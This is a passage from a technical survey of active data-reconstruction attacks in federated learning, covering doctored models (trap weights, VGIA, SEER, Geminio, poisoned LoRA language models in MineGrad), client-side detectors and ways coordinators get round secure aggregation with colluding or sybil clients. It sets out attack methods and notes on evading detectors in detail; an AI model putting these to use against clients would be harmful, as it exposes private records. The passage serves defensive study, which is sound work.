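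More neurons and smaller batches help the attacker. With 3,000 neurons, the attack recovered 64% to 100% of the images in a batch of 20, and 40% to 50% of those in a batch of 200.

The coordinator can use trap weights without inserting a layer. In a convolutional network, it can set the early filters to pass the image unchanged to the first fully connected layer. Pooling layers, which shrink the image, make the recovered copy coarser.

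Several local training steps do not always protect the client. In a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with batches of ten, the coordinator recovered 58% of the records after one local epoch and 62% after five. Local training gave more protection in convolutional networks, because it soon disturbed the filters that passed the image through. On ImageNet, the distance between the original and recovered images rose from 0.0014 after one epoch to 139 after two.

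Averaging over many clients is a stronger obstacle. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, the share of records recovered fell from 54% to 2%. The coordinator therefore has to read each client's update before combining it with the others.

### Gradient magnification

Carletti and colleagues describe *gradient magnification* (Wen and colleagues, 2022) as an attack in which the coordinator sets most of the weights in the final classification layer to zero, so that one record's gradient dominates the average. The coordinator does not have to change the architecture.

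The coordinator can single out a record by targeting one class and then a narrow range of some feature within that class, much as in binning. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *No More Guessing* that this requires auxiliary data with a similar distribution. Boenisch and colleagues write that the attack also needs many updates from the same client.

Gradient magnification makes a large batch's gradient close to that of a single record, but the coordinator still has to reconstruct the record by ordinary gradient inversion. In Valadi and colleagues' tests, inversion mostly failed even with a single image. They did not test doctored models, but their result suggests that isolating a record's gradient may not be enough to reveal the record.

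### Searching for records slice by slice

If two photographs share a bin, the division gives an obvious double exposure, but two census records may combine into a plausible third person. An attacker without access to the original data could end up with hundreds of real records and hundreds of false ones, and no way to tell them apart.

To try to solve this problem, Diana and colleagues built on CTP, an attack they had published in *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025). In both attacks, all the doctored neurons have the same weights $w$ but different biases. Neuron $i$ switches between inactive and active at a flat boundary, $w \cdot x + b_i = 0$. These boundaries are parallel, so they cut the data into slices, and subtracting the gradients of neurons with neighbouring boundaries gives a vector for each slice.

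Binning requires some knowledge of the data because it fixes the slices in advance, whereas CTP searches for them. The coordinator first spreads the boundaries over the whole possible range. A slice vector of zero means the slice is empty. In each later round, the coordinator places new boundaries inside the slices that are not empty, until every remaining slice is narrower than a chosen width $\varepsilon$. CTP recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images from one batch in ten rounds.

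CTP cannot detect whether a slice contains one record or several. If two records lie closer together than $\varepsilon$, it returns a blend of them as if it were a real record. A very small $\varepsilon$ avoids this but wastes rounds cutting up slices that already contain only one record.

The newer attack, VGIA (verifiable gradient inversion attack), adds a test. A slice vector is a sum of the records in the slice, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's error on that record. Before the next round, the coordinator draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes the errors and therefore the factors.

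Suppose a slice contains the records $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its vector is $2x_1 + x_2$. In the next round, the coordinator divides the slice in two. If each half contains one record, the new vectors might be $3x_1$ and $5x_2$. The old vector is a combination of these, two thirds of the first plus one fifth of the second. If both records are still in the same half, the new vector is $3x_1 + 5x_2$, and no multiple of it equals $2x_1 + x_2$. The coordinator therefore checks whether

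$$s^{t} \in \operatorname{span}\big(s^{t+1}_1,\, s^{t+1}_2,\, \dots\big),$$

where $s^t$ is the old slice vector and the others are its new parts. Diana and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, this holds only if every part that is not empty contains exactly one record.

The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, which cannot be true if the slice contains more records than each record has features. The proof also fails if two records are identical, because no boundary can separate them, although the recovered features would still be correct.

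After isolating a record, the coordinator recovers its features by division. It can then use the features and the model to search for the target, the value the model was supposed to predict, that would have produced the observed gradient. With a squared-error loss, only one target fits. The clinics in the running example would therefore reveal each patient's length of stay along with their other details.

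### Results on tables

In the main test, a client trained a small fully connected network to predict income from 2,048 Californian census records. VGIA recovered all 2,048 in 11 rounds, confirmed them in the twelfth and returned no false ones. CTP took 20 rounds, even though Diana and colleagues gave it the smallest gap between any two records, which a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, CTP had found more real records than VGIA, nearly 1,000, but had also returned about 430 false ones.

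On a table of house sales, VGIA again recovered the whole dataset within 11 rounds. With $\varepsilon$ set too large, CTP found at most 1,000 real records and returned about 420 false ones. On measurements from smartphone motion sensors, rounding errors prevented both attacks from recovering the whole dataset.

The certificate becomes less reliable when clients take several local steps, because the boundaries move during training. Diana and colleagues tested this with 1,024 census records and 30 attack rounds. After one local epoch with batches of 512, VGIA returned 804 real records and 182 false ones. After five epochs with batches of 128, it returned 259 real records and 27 false ones.

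VGIA needs no auxiliary data beyond the possible range of each feature, and fully connected networks are common for tabular data. But the same client has to take part in about a dozen rounds with the same data, which a hospital is much more likely to do than a phone. If the model in the Swedish heart-failure project had a fully connected first layer, a coordinator that tampered with the weights could have posed a much greater risk than a passive one.

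### Training the shared model to leak

Binning, trap weights and VGIA use weights designed by hand, but in SEER (Garov and colleagues, 2024) the coordinator trains them. Before the attack, it uses auxiliary data to train the shared model $f$ together with two secret networks. The *disaggregator* $d$ filters the client's gradient, and the *reconstructor* $r$ turns what remains into an image. The coordinator also picks a property that usually only one record in a batch will have, such as being very dark.

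As Wang and Li give the objective, training minimises

$$\big\| r(d(g_{\text{rec}})) - x_{\text{rec}} \big\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{others}} \big\| d(g_i) \big\|^2.$$

The first term makes the reconstruction of the chosen image accurate. The second pushes $d$ to map every other record's gradient to zero. The attack relies on the client's gradient being the sum of the individual records' gradients. If $d$ is linear and maps every gradient except the chosen record's to zero, then $d(g_1 + \dots + g_B) = d(g_{\text{rec}})$.

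In a large batch, a fixed threshold such as "darker than 0.2" isolates exactly one record at most about 37% of the time, for the same reason as one-shot binning. SEER reportedly isolates one record more than 90% of the time with batches of 512. Wang and Li attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales values by the current batch's mean and variance, so each image's values depend on how it compares with the rest of the batch. The doctored model can therefore select the *darkest* image in the batch, and almost every batch has exactly one.

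Many newer networks normalise each record separately, and Wang and Li conclude that SEER cannot work on them. Their formula supports only a weaker conclusion, because a coordinator that succeeds in 37% of rounds would still have about a 75% chance of capturing at least one image over three rounds. The coordinator also usually chooses the architecture, so it could choose one with batch normalisation.

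Their objection about local training is stronger. SEER relies on finely tuned weights, and a client that takes many local steps soon replaces them with weights suited to its own task. Wang and Li note that the attack weakens considerably after as few as five rounds of ordinary single-step training.

Geminio (Shan and colleagues, 2025) lets a malicious coordinator describe the records it wants in words, such as "human faces" or "any weapons". Carletti and colleagues explain that a vision-language model scores how well each of the coordinator's auxiliary images matches the description. The coordinator then trains the shared model to have a high loss on matching images and a low loss on the rest.

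A record barely affects the gradient if the model's prediction for it is nearly right. In the one-weight clinic model, a patient's gradient is the prediction error. If 63 patients have errors of 0.01 days and one has an error of 5 days, that one patient accounts for 89% of the total. Geminio makes the matching images dominate the client's update in the same way. It then recovers them with ordinary gradient inversion, as gradient magnification does.

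### Poisoned pretrained models

Federated learning often starts from a large pretrained model, which clients download once and adapt to their task. Under LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they freeze the original weights $W$ and train only two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. If $W$ has 768 rows and columns and the *rank* $r$ is 4, the client trains and returns 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

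Fine-tuning with LoRA makes the earlier attacks harder, because a LoRA matrix usually has no ReLU after it to separate records. DAGER, the passive attack on text, works on LoRA only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the LoRA rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. But the coordinator often supplies the pretrained model too, and can tamper with it.

Feng and Tramèr (2024) did this for clients that train all the weights. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains that this type of attack carries each token unchanged to a trainable layer, where no two tokens activate the same neurons. The paper's attack, also called MineGrad, extends the idea to LoRA. The coordinator prepares the model as follows.

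1. Language models add a vector to each token to mark its position in the text. The coordinator changes these vectors so that each position has its own pair of coordinates, one with the value 100 and the other −100.
2. It sets most of the frozen layers to pass tokens through unchanged. It sets $B$ to zero and chooses $A$ so that each column of $B$ corresponds to one position.
3. It makes the last transformer layer average all the tokens, so that the final prediction, and therefore the gradient, depends on every one of them.

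Let $y^{(i)}$ be token $i$ with its position vector added, and let $p$ and $q$ be the marked coordinates for position $n$. The gradient for column $n$ of $B$ is then roughly

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_n} \approx C \sum_i y^{(i)}_p\, y^{(i)}_q\; y^{(i)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. (The product appears because the model normalises each token, so a change in one coordinate affects the others.) For the token at position $n$, the product is about −10,000. For the others, both coordinates normally lie between −1 and 1, so the product is at most 1 in size. The column is therefore almost exactly a multiple of one token. The coordinator rescales it, subtracts the position vector and looks up the word.

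Each layer reveals as many tokens as the rank, so the coordinator uses several layers to read longer texts. With a rank of 4, four layers are enough for 16 tokens.

Sami and colleagues tried to recover 16-token texts from five datasets, using four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models. They measured the results with BLEU, which rates how closely runs of words match the original, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores were between 0.98 and 1 on every dataset for three of the models, and between 0.73 and 0.82 for BERT-large.

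When a batch contains several texts, each column reveals an average of the words at one position, and the coordinator looks for the vocabulary entries most similar to that average. It recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, and between 42% and 52% from batches of 64. The coordinator learns which words appear at each position but not which text each one came from.

The attack also works on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, much as language models process text as a sequence of tokens. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the recovered images closely resembled the originals, with an average score of about 0.2 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where 0 means no difference.

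MineGrad failed when clients clipped their gradients to a limit of 1, but this may depend on how the clipping works. If clipping only scales the whole gradient down, the coordinator could probably scale it back up, because it knows that the position marker should equal 100.

The attacks therefore suit different settings:

| Attack | Data the coordinator needs | Model | Training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
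| Binning | Rough distribution of one quantity | Large fully connected layer, often inserted | One round |
| Trap weights | One batch of similar data, or leaked records | Fully connected layer with ReLU | One round; several local steps harm it mainly in convolutional networks |
| Gradient magnification | Similar dataset | Existing classifier | Many updates from one client |
| VGIA | Range of each feature | Fully connected first layer with ReLU | About 12 rounds on the same data, with one full-batch step in each |
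| SEER | Similar dataset | Batch normalisation for its high success rate | One local step |
| Geminio | Similar images and a vision-language model | Existing classifier | Few local steps |
| MineGrad | None | Doctored pretrained model with LoRA | One local step |

### Accuracy during and after an attack

A doctored model is usually bad at its official task. In Boenisch and colleagues' tests with several local epochs, models with trap weights began at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. This looks normal in the first round, because an honest model with random weights does no better. Later in training, a doctored model causes a sudden drop in accuracy. When Carletti and colleagues sent SEER and Geminio models to a client in round 150, accuracy on that client's data fell sharply for that round.

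A coordinator that attacks only occasionally can still train an accurate shared model. It can store the correct weights, read the victim's update and leave that update out of the average. In Carletti and colleagues' simulations, the coordinator sent the doctored model to two chosen clients and the correct one to the others, and it behaved honestly in all other rounds.

If the coordinator attacks clinic A in the first round of FedSGD and averages only the gradients from B and C, the shared weight rises from 0 to 3.0 instead of 2.8. If the next round is honest, it reaches 4.3 instead of 4.2. The difference halves in every honest round, so the weight still settles at 5.6. Only an attack on clinic A in every round would leave a lasting error, because the model would settle at 6, the average for the other two clinics.

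VGIA requires more hostile rounds, and its random last layer makes the victim's model useless in each one. However, the slices depend only on the client's data and the weights the coordinator chooses, so the coordinator could spread a dozen hostile rounds among hundreds of honest ones, as long as the client's data stay the same.

MineGrad is harder to hide in this way. Its altered layers no longer contain what the model learned in pretraining, and later honest rounds cannot restore this because they train only the small LoRA matrices. To get a good shared model, the coordinator would have to send the poisoned base only to its victim and a sound one to everyone else. Sami and colleagues do not try to preserve accuracy. They argue that one round is enough and that training often runs unattended at night, so a client may notice the poor performance only after the coordinator has recovered its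 data. They leave a stealthier version to future work and cite Feng and Tramèr's attack as one that preserves training performance.

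## What a client can check before it trains

Before training a model it receives, a client can check for tampering by inspecting the weights and running the model on its own records. If something looks wrong, it can refuse to train and withhold its update. The checks range from comparing a list of layers, which takes almost no effort, to computing a separate gradient for every record under two models.

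### Layers and filters

The easiest check is to keep an independent copy of the architecture and reject any model that doesn't match. This stops binning attacks that insert a layer.

A coordinator that cannot add a layer can still use trap weights, but in a convolutional network it then has to make the early filters pass the image through unchanged. A filter is a small grid of weights, and a pass-through filter has only one that is not zero. Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the paper that introduced SEER, test for this by dividing a filter's largest weight by the sum of the others, ignoring signs:

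$$\frac{\max_j |v_j|}{\sum_j |v_j| - \max_j |v_j|}.$$

A pure pass-through filter scores infinity. Every score was below 0.3 in eight snapshots from honest training and four SEER models. The test therefore separates pass-through filters from ordinary ones, but it cannot detect SEER.

Wang and Li suggest a similar inspection for language models. One attack on text sets the query weights in the attention layers to zero and the key weights to an identity matrix, a pattern a client could easily recognise.

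### D-SNR: does one record dominate?

Gradient magnification leaves the early filters alone, but it makes one record's gradient much larger than the rest. A client can measure this on its own batch before it sends anything. Garov and colleagues call their measure the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W}\; \frac{\max_i \|g_i^W\|}{\sum_i \|g_i^W\| - \max_i \|g_i^W\|}.$$

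Here $g_i^W$ is the gradient of record $i$'s loss with respect to the weights $W$ of one layer, and the outer maximum is taken over all fully connected and convolutional layers. A score of 1 means that one record's gradient is as large as all the others added together. Wang and Li treat this score as the alarm level.

If the gradients from 64 patients are equally large, the score is 1/63, or about 0.016. In the earlier clinic example, with 63 errors of 0.01 days and one of 5 days, the score is 5/0.63, or about 7.9.

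D-SNR works well against gradient magnification. Garov and colleagues attacked 100 batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and checked each attack with D-SNR and the filter test. The strongest version of gradient magnification recovered an image from 77 batches, but only 4 of those attacks escaped detection. Weaker versions had at most 8 undetected successes. SEER recovered an image from 90 batches, and the checks detected none of these attacks.

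SEER evades D-SNR because no record stands out in the gradient that the client sees. SEER separates records only after the coordinator has applied its secret disaggregator.

D-SNR also misses binning. Wang and Li ran a binning attack with 128 bins on ResNet-18, and D-SNR stayed close to 0 even though the doctored layer was plainly abnormal, with identical weights in every neuron and biases in almost perfect order. Binning assigns records to different neurons without making any one record dominate the layer as a whole. Wang and Li add that the calculation may have left out the inserted layer. A separate score for each neuron might detect binning, but it would also flag honest models, because Boenisch and colleagues found that ordinary random weights leave some neurons active for only one record.

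Carletti and colleagues consider D-SNR inadequate against Geminio too, but they report no scores for that attack. Geminio makes the records that match a description dominate the update, so D-SNR would probably rise whenever a batch contains just one match.

An honest model can also have a high D-SNR, for example when it has overfitted. Garov and colleagues see this as desirable, because such a model does expose a record. A high D-SNR is therefore a reason to withhold an update but not proof of an attack.

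### Watching a short warm-up

Wang and Li propose a check that uses neither the client's earlier models nor knowledge of a particular attack. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its own records and watches how the model changes. After each step, it records the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in the layers that attackers usually target, such as the first and last fully connected layers. It also records the outputs of up to three batch normalisation layers, because SEER exploits those. It then compares each new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the earlier ones:

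$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If any score exceeds a threshold, the client sits out the round. The warm-up took less than a second on a desktop graphics card.

There is little published evidence for this detector. Wang and Li report scores for a centrally trained, honest ResNet-18 and for the same type of network under gradient magnification. The honest model's highest scores stayed below 4,000. Under attack, the biases of the fully connected layer scored about 98 billion, but the highest score reported for its weights was about 2,160, within the honest model's range. Wang and Li give no numerical threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

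They describe the detector as a defence against all known attacks of this kind, but they report no test on SEER. They report testing only one attack, which D-SNR already detects with a score of infinity.

The honest scores may be high because the history is short. If a layer has barely changed over four steps, $\sigma$ is close to zero, and a modest change in the fifth step produces a very high score.

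Wang and Li also claim more broadly that these attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy. They can point to visible patterns for attacks with handcrafted weights, but for SEER they rely on its need for batch normalisation and on the effect of local training.

Garov and colleagues' measurements give some support to the point about local training. When eight clients continued training from a SEER model, the coordinator could recover an image from 94% of batches after two rounds, but from only 26% after four and 6% after five. This suggests that SEER would fail against clients that take many local steps. A client that takes one step per round remains vulnerable, because the coordinator can send fresh doctored weights whenever it wants to attack. For such clients, the claim depends on a detector that works against SEER.

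### Comparing the new model with the last one

Carletti and colleagues built such a detector. Garov and colleagues had doubted that clients could detect SEER by tracking the loss, because one client's loss varies a lot from round to round. Carletti and colleagues' detector reduces this problem by testing two models on the same records: the one the client has just received and the one it trained when it last took part. The detector combines three algorithms.

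The first examines the structure of the weights and needs no data. For each fully connected layer, it measures the average distance between the neurons' weight vectors, how varied the individual weights are, and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced. It also computes the rank ratio,

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{rank}(W)}{\min(n, d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of neurons and $d$ the number of inputs. The rank is the number of neurons whose weights are not combinations of the others'. In a binning layer, all the neurons have the same weights, so the distance is zero and the rank is 1. In the *paired-weight* attack, every second neuron's weights are a negative multiple of its partner's, so at most one of the two is active and the rank is halved. A single abnormal result raises the alarm.

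The second algorithm compares losses, record by record, and raises the alarm if at least two of these four conditions hold under the standard settings:

- The highest loss is above 10 and more than ten times its old value.
- More than 10% of records have a loss more than three standard deviations above the old mean.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
- The standard deviation divided by the mean has grown by more than half.

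Suppose a client has 100 records with an average loss of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a maximum of 2. If a Geminio model raises one record's loss to 40 and leaves the others unchanged, the first and fourth conditions hold and the client stops.

The third algorithm is designed to detect SEER, which makes the records' gradients unusually small. It checks whether the average gradient size has fallen by more than half, whether the spread of sizes has fallen by more than a fifth, and whether the average is below a tenth of its old value. It raises the alarm if at least two of these conditions hold. A fall of more than 90% in the average is enough on its own, because it meets both the first and third conditions.

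Carletti and colleagues tested the combined detector on four attacks and five image datasets, with 10 clients over 200 rounds and with 100 clients over 100 rounds. A fifth of the clients were possible victims. The detector caught every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients (a true positive rate of 1.000). The false positive rate, the share of honest models that raised an alarm, varied considerably.

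| Attack | False positive rate, 10 clients | False positive rate, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA (a form of binning) | 0 to 0.339 | 0 to 0.001 |
| Paired weights | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.002 |
| SEER | 0 to 0.073 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Geminio | 0 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence than Wang and Li's, and it contradicts the view that SEER is undetectable. It also supports their trade-off claim for these four attacks as published.

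The two highest false positive rates were 0.339 on CIFAR-10 and 0.243 on Fashion-MNIST, and most of these false alarms came from the loss comparison. With more conservative thresholds, the rates fell to 0.041 and 0.037, while the true positive rate stayed close to 1.

The false positive rate is hard to predict. In the main tests, clients held different mixtures of classes. When Carletti and colleagues gave them similar data instead, the rate for one Geminio setting with 10 clients rose from 0 to 0.228, although similar data might seem the easier case.

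The conservative settings may also weaken the structural test, because pairing all the neurons in a layer typically gives a rank ratio of 0.5 and the conservative rule raises an alarm only below 0.5. The other tests might still detect the attack, but the published curve for different thresholds covers only Scale-MIA. Carletti and colleagues say the other cases behave similarly.

### What the false alarms would cost

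Ten clients that check every model over 200 rounds perform 2,000 checks. If the highest false positive rate, 0.339, held throughout, they would raise about 680 false alarms. At the conservative rate of 0.041, they would raise about 80.

| | Standard thresholds | Conservative thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.339 | 0.041 |
| False alarms in total | about 680 | about 80 |
| False alarms per client | about 68 | about 8 |
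| Rounds with at least one, if alarms are independent | 98% | 34% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because an honest model that changes sharply may alarm several clients at once.

If the coordinator attacked two clients in each of four rounds, there would be eight true alarms. Even with the conservative thresholds, only about one alarm in eleven would be true.

A client that skips the round after each alarm could probably tolerate eight false alarms. It would lose 4% of its rounds, and an honest coordinator would lose 4% of the client's updates. With 68 false alarms, the client would miss a third of the training. Leaving the federation after the first alarm would be impractical in either case.

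In Carletti and colleagues' structural algorithm, the client stops training and notifies the server, the party it suspects. A dishonest server could use these messages to learn which doctored models raise alarms. Clients would benefit more from warning one another, but they usually have no direct way to do so.

The checks also take time. On a data-centre graphics card, the structural algorithm took 0.16 seconds for ResNet-18, the loss comparison 1.4 seconds and the gradient comparison 10.5 seconds. Carletti and colleagues call the methods lightweight, which is fair for a hospital with a server but doubtful for a phone.

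### Replacing a suspicious neuron

A client may be able to remove a malicious change and keep training. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* (Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, 2025) develops such a defence against attacks that infer one sensitive fact about a person, such as whether someone in a photograph is male. The coordinator already knows the rest of the person's record.

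Both attacks build on an earlier method in which the coordinator trains a neuron to respond to only one target record. If the neuron's weights change during training, some client probably holds that record. In the first attack, MIA2AIA, the coordinator prepares one neuron for each possible value of the missing attribute and checks which one responds.

The second, AAI, needs only one neuron and reads the answer from the sign of its gradient. It uses an activation function called ELU, whose slope is

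$$\text{ELU}'(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x > 0 \\ a e^{x} & x \le 0. \end{cases}$$

With a negative $a$, the slope is positive for inputs above zero, negative for inputs just below zero and almost zero for very negative inputs. The coordinator trains the neuron so that these three cases correspond to the target with the attribute, the target without it and everyone else. The parameter $a$ is normally positive, so a client could notice this attack by checking the architecture, without inspecting the weights.

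Gomes and colleagues tested the attacks on CelebA and on about 65,000 decisions by 93 Android users to grant or refuse app permissions. They measured success with a version of the *AUC*, the probability that an attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On CelebA, AAI scored around 80% or more for every attribute and above 90% for some, while MIA2AIA was mostly close to guessing. On the permission data, AAI exceeded 70% for only a few attributes.

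They then compared three ways for a client to detect the attacks:

- BADAcc raises an alarm if the model's accuracy on the client's data falls by more than three standard deviations since the previous round.
- BADAUC raises an alarm if the model's own AUC changes by more than a chosen amount.
- WADM compares the distribution of each neuron's weights with the previous round's and restores the old weights of any neuron that has changed too much.

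WADM measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It sorts each neuron's old and new weights into the same set of intervals and computes

$$\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of old and new weights in interval $i$. It also computes the sum with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, and uses the smaller result.

WADM detected nearly every attack on both datasets. BADAUC detected all of them on CelebA and about 90% on the permission data. BADAcc missed up to about 13% of AAI attacks on CelebA and detected no more than 80% of MIA2AIA attacks on the permission data. After WADM restored the old weights, both attacks did no better than guessing.

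On the permission data, BADAcc gave false alarms for about 8% of users and BADAUC for about 3%, while WADM's rate was close to zero. These rates are not directly comparable, because WADM's is the share of honest neurons that it flags. With 128 neurons, a rate of 0.1% would mean a 12% chance of flagging at least one honest neuron in a round. However, a false alarm does much less harm under WADM, because the client only resets one neuron, whereas the other two methods make the client leave.

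Gomes and colleagues chose the thresholds for BADAUC and WADM partly by how well they worked against the attacks, which a real client could not do. A fixed threshold chosen to limit false alarms gave similar results for WADM, although it missed more of the individual neurons used by MIA2AIA. Honest weights change quickly in the first few rounds, so a low threshold produces many false alarms then.

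### Coordinators that adapt

Carletti and colleagues tested their detector against four attacks that all appeared before it. They did not test it against a coordinator that knew about the detector and tried to evade it. Gomes and colleagues did not run such a test either, and they suggest that subtler changes might succeed. In split learning, SplitSpy defeated SplitGuard by exploiting how SplitGuard worked.

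The SEER and Geminio attacks produce their doctored weights by training, so a coordinator could add a penalty for unusual losses or gradients to that training. If Wang and Li's trade-off holds, the attack would then recover much less data, but nobody has measured this for Carletti and colleagues' detector.

Handcrafted attacks could also become harder to detect. The rank test covers a whole layer, and its standard threshold is 0.8, so it may miss an attack that alters only a small share of the neurons, though such an attack would recover fewer records. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) includes attacks that change only the biases. These would not affect three of the four structural scores, which depend only on weights, and the fourth detects only biases that are sorted or evenly spaced.

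Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply the weights they receive "without verification", and VGIA depends heavily on this assumption. VGIA's doctored neurons all share the same weights, much like those of Scale-MIA, which the detector caught in every run. VGIA's random last layer should also raise the client's losses, and the attack needs about a dozen rounds, which gives the client repeated chances to notice it.

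Carletti and colleagues did not test their detector against VGIA because VGIA is newer. The detector's thresholds might also need adjusting for tabular data. A loss limit of 10 suits image classifiers, but the size of a squared error in income depends on the units used. If a table has only a few columns, a few ordinary neurons are enough to give the layer full rank, even if all the others are identical.

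### First rounds, rare selection and small datasets

In its first round, a client has no earlier model of its own to use in the loss and gradient comparisons. Carletti and colleagues suggest using a randomly initialised model or a public pretrained one instead. The structural algorithm and Wang and Li's warm-up do not need an earlier model.

A random model is a poor baseline for a client that joins late. A well-trained honest model often has much smaller gradients than a random one, and the third algorithm treats such a drop as a sign of SEER. A client that first joins in round 150 could therefore reject an honest model.

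Carletti and colleagues tested infrequent participation, with 30% of clients joining each round. The AUC for detecting SEER and Geminio was between 0.989 and 0.999. But at that rate, a client has a 97% chance of joining at least once in the first ten rounds, so the test provides little evidence about clients that first join later. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a typical phone is likely to take part only once, so late first-time participants are the norm in large deployments.

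Small datasets were less of a problem, as the detector caught every attack in the main tests, where victims held only 64 or 100 records. BADAcc can have trouble with large datasets, because its safety margin of three standard deviations shrinks as the dataset grows. At 80% accuracy, the margin is 12 percentage points for a client with 100 records but only 1.2 points for one with 10,000, so a small, harmless drop in accuracy could trigger a false alarm for the larger client.

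### Poisoned baselines and unaltered models

If the pretrained model is poisoned, the first model the client receives is already compromised, so comparing later models with it may show nothing unusual. The best defence is to get the pretrained model from an independent source and check that the coordinator's copy is identical. This is impossible if the coordinator trained the model itself and never published it.

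MineGrad relies on a poisoned model of this kind. An automatic check can stop the update before it leaves the device, so the argument by Sami and colleagues that training often runs unattended matters less here. The loss comparison might detect MineGrad if the client had a sound baseline, and the structural algorithm might flag the layers that pass tokens through unchanged.

The structural algorithm would need changes before clients could use it with LoRA. In ordinary LoRA training, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, so its neurons are identical and its rank is zero, and the algorithm would therefore reject every honest model in the first round.

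None of these comparisons can detect a coordinator that sends the correct model. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) studies attacks that use the correct model and notes that clients may detect active attacks by inspecting the model. Kalikman and colleagues make a similar point in their paper on TIGER. A client can still use D-SNR to check whether the correct model exposes one record, but TIGER can recover text from a whole batch without any single record dominating the gradient.

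## Fake registrations, client selection and secure aggregation

TIGER works on correct weights, so a client cannot stop it by inspecting the model. However, it requires the coordinator to see each client's gradient separately, as do most attacks with doctored models. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the coordinator only the sum of the updates. A dishonest coordinator can get around it by choosing who else contributes to the sum, or which weights they train.

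### How masks cancel in the sum

The standard secure aggregation protocol comes from Bonawitz and colleagues (2017). Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a pairwise mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out when the coordinator sums the updates.

In the clinic example, the gradients at $w = 0$ were −2, −4 and −7. To produce a weighted average, each clinic multiplies its gradient by its number of patients before masking it.

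| Clinic | True value | A–B mask | A–C mask | B–C mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | +300 | +50 | | 330 |
| B | −120 | −300 | | +700 | 280 |
| C | −420 | | −50 | −700 | −1,170 |
| Total | −560 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −560 |

The coordinator sees only the last column. It divides the total by 100 patients and gets the correct average, −5.6. In the real protocol, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the true one.

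The clients set up their masks through the coordinator without revealing the masks to it. Each client publishes a public key and keeps a private one. Any two clients can then derive the same secret by each combining their own private key with the other's public key.

Phones often lose their connection. If clinic B drops out after agreeing on its masks, the messages from A and C add up to −840 instead of −440, because nothing cancels their masks with B. Each client therefore splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ clients can combine their shares to rebuild B's key, and the coordinator can then calculate and remove the leftover masks.

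On its own, this repair would create a loophole. The coordinator could receive B's 280, falsely announce that B had dropped out, obtain B's masks and calculate 280 + 300 − 700 = −120. Each client therefore adds a second mask $q_i$, which it chooses alone and also splits into shares. With $x_i$ for client $i$'s update and $p_{i,j}$ for the mask it shares with client $j$, the full message is

$$y_i = x_i - \sum_{j<i} p_{i,j} + \sum_{j>i} p_{i,j} + q_i.$$

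If a client has dropped out, the others reveal their shares of its key; otherwise, they reveal their shares of its second mask. They never reveal both for the same client.

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, explain how colluding clients defeat this rule. Suppose 100 clients take part and the threshold $t$ is 67. A coordinator that controls 34 of them can split the 66 honest clients into two groups of 33, then tell one group that the target has dropped out and the other that it has not. Each group supplies 33 shares and the coordinator's own clients supply 34, so the coordinator can rebuild both of the target's secrets. In general, with $s$ participants, the attack works once the number of colluding clients $x$ satisfies

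$$x \ge 2t - s.$$

A higher threshold makes this harder. With $t = 90$, the coordinator would need 80 colluding clients, but the round would fail if more than ten phones dropped out. Sybil clients also count towards the threshold.

The basic protocol repeats its set-up in every round. *Flamingo* (2023) avoids this, which considerably shortens a full training run. According to *Chu-ko-nu* (2024), a later protocol for many rounds, Flamingo relies on a pre-selected group of clients, called decryptors, who help the coordinator remove the masks and pass new key shares to the decryptors for the next round. This requires fewer messages but concentrates trust in a small group. A coordinator that controlled enough decryptors could unmask individual updates, so it must not be free to choose them.

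### Filling a round with sybil clients

A coordinator can also bypass secure aggregation by choosing the participants, without attacking the cryptography. In the attack that Boenisch and colleagues published in 2023, the coordinator selects one target and gives every other place to a sybil client. If clinics B and C are sybils that send 0, the sum equals clinic A's value, −20.

The sybils can train on public data and return ordinary updates instead of zeros, because the coordinator knows what they sent and can subtract it. Boenisch and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, requiring every participant to prove that it calculated its update correctly would not help.

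The target may not receive anything unusual either. Boenisch and colleagues combined their sybils with trap weights, which a client might notice. But a coordinator trying to recover text could send the correct model, use sybils to isolate one client's gradient and then run TIGER on it. Every step would be permitted, and any alarm raised by a check on the weights would be false.

### What remains of the shared noise

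Many systems combine secure aggregation with *distributed differential privacy*, in which each client adds a small share of the noise. If $c$ is the limit to which clients clip their updates and $\sigma$ sets the intended noise level, the sum should carry noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma c$. Each of the $M$ participants adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma c}{\sqrt{M-1}}.$$

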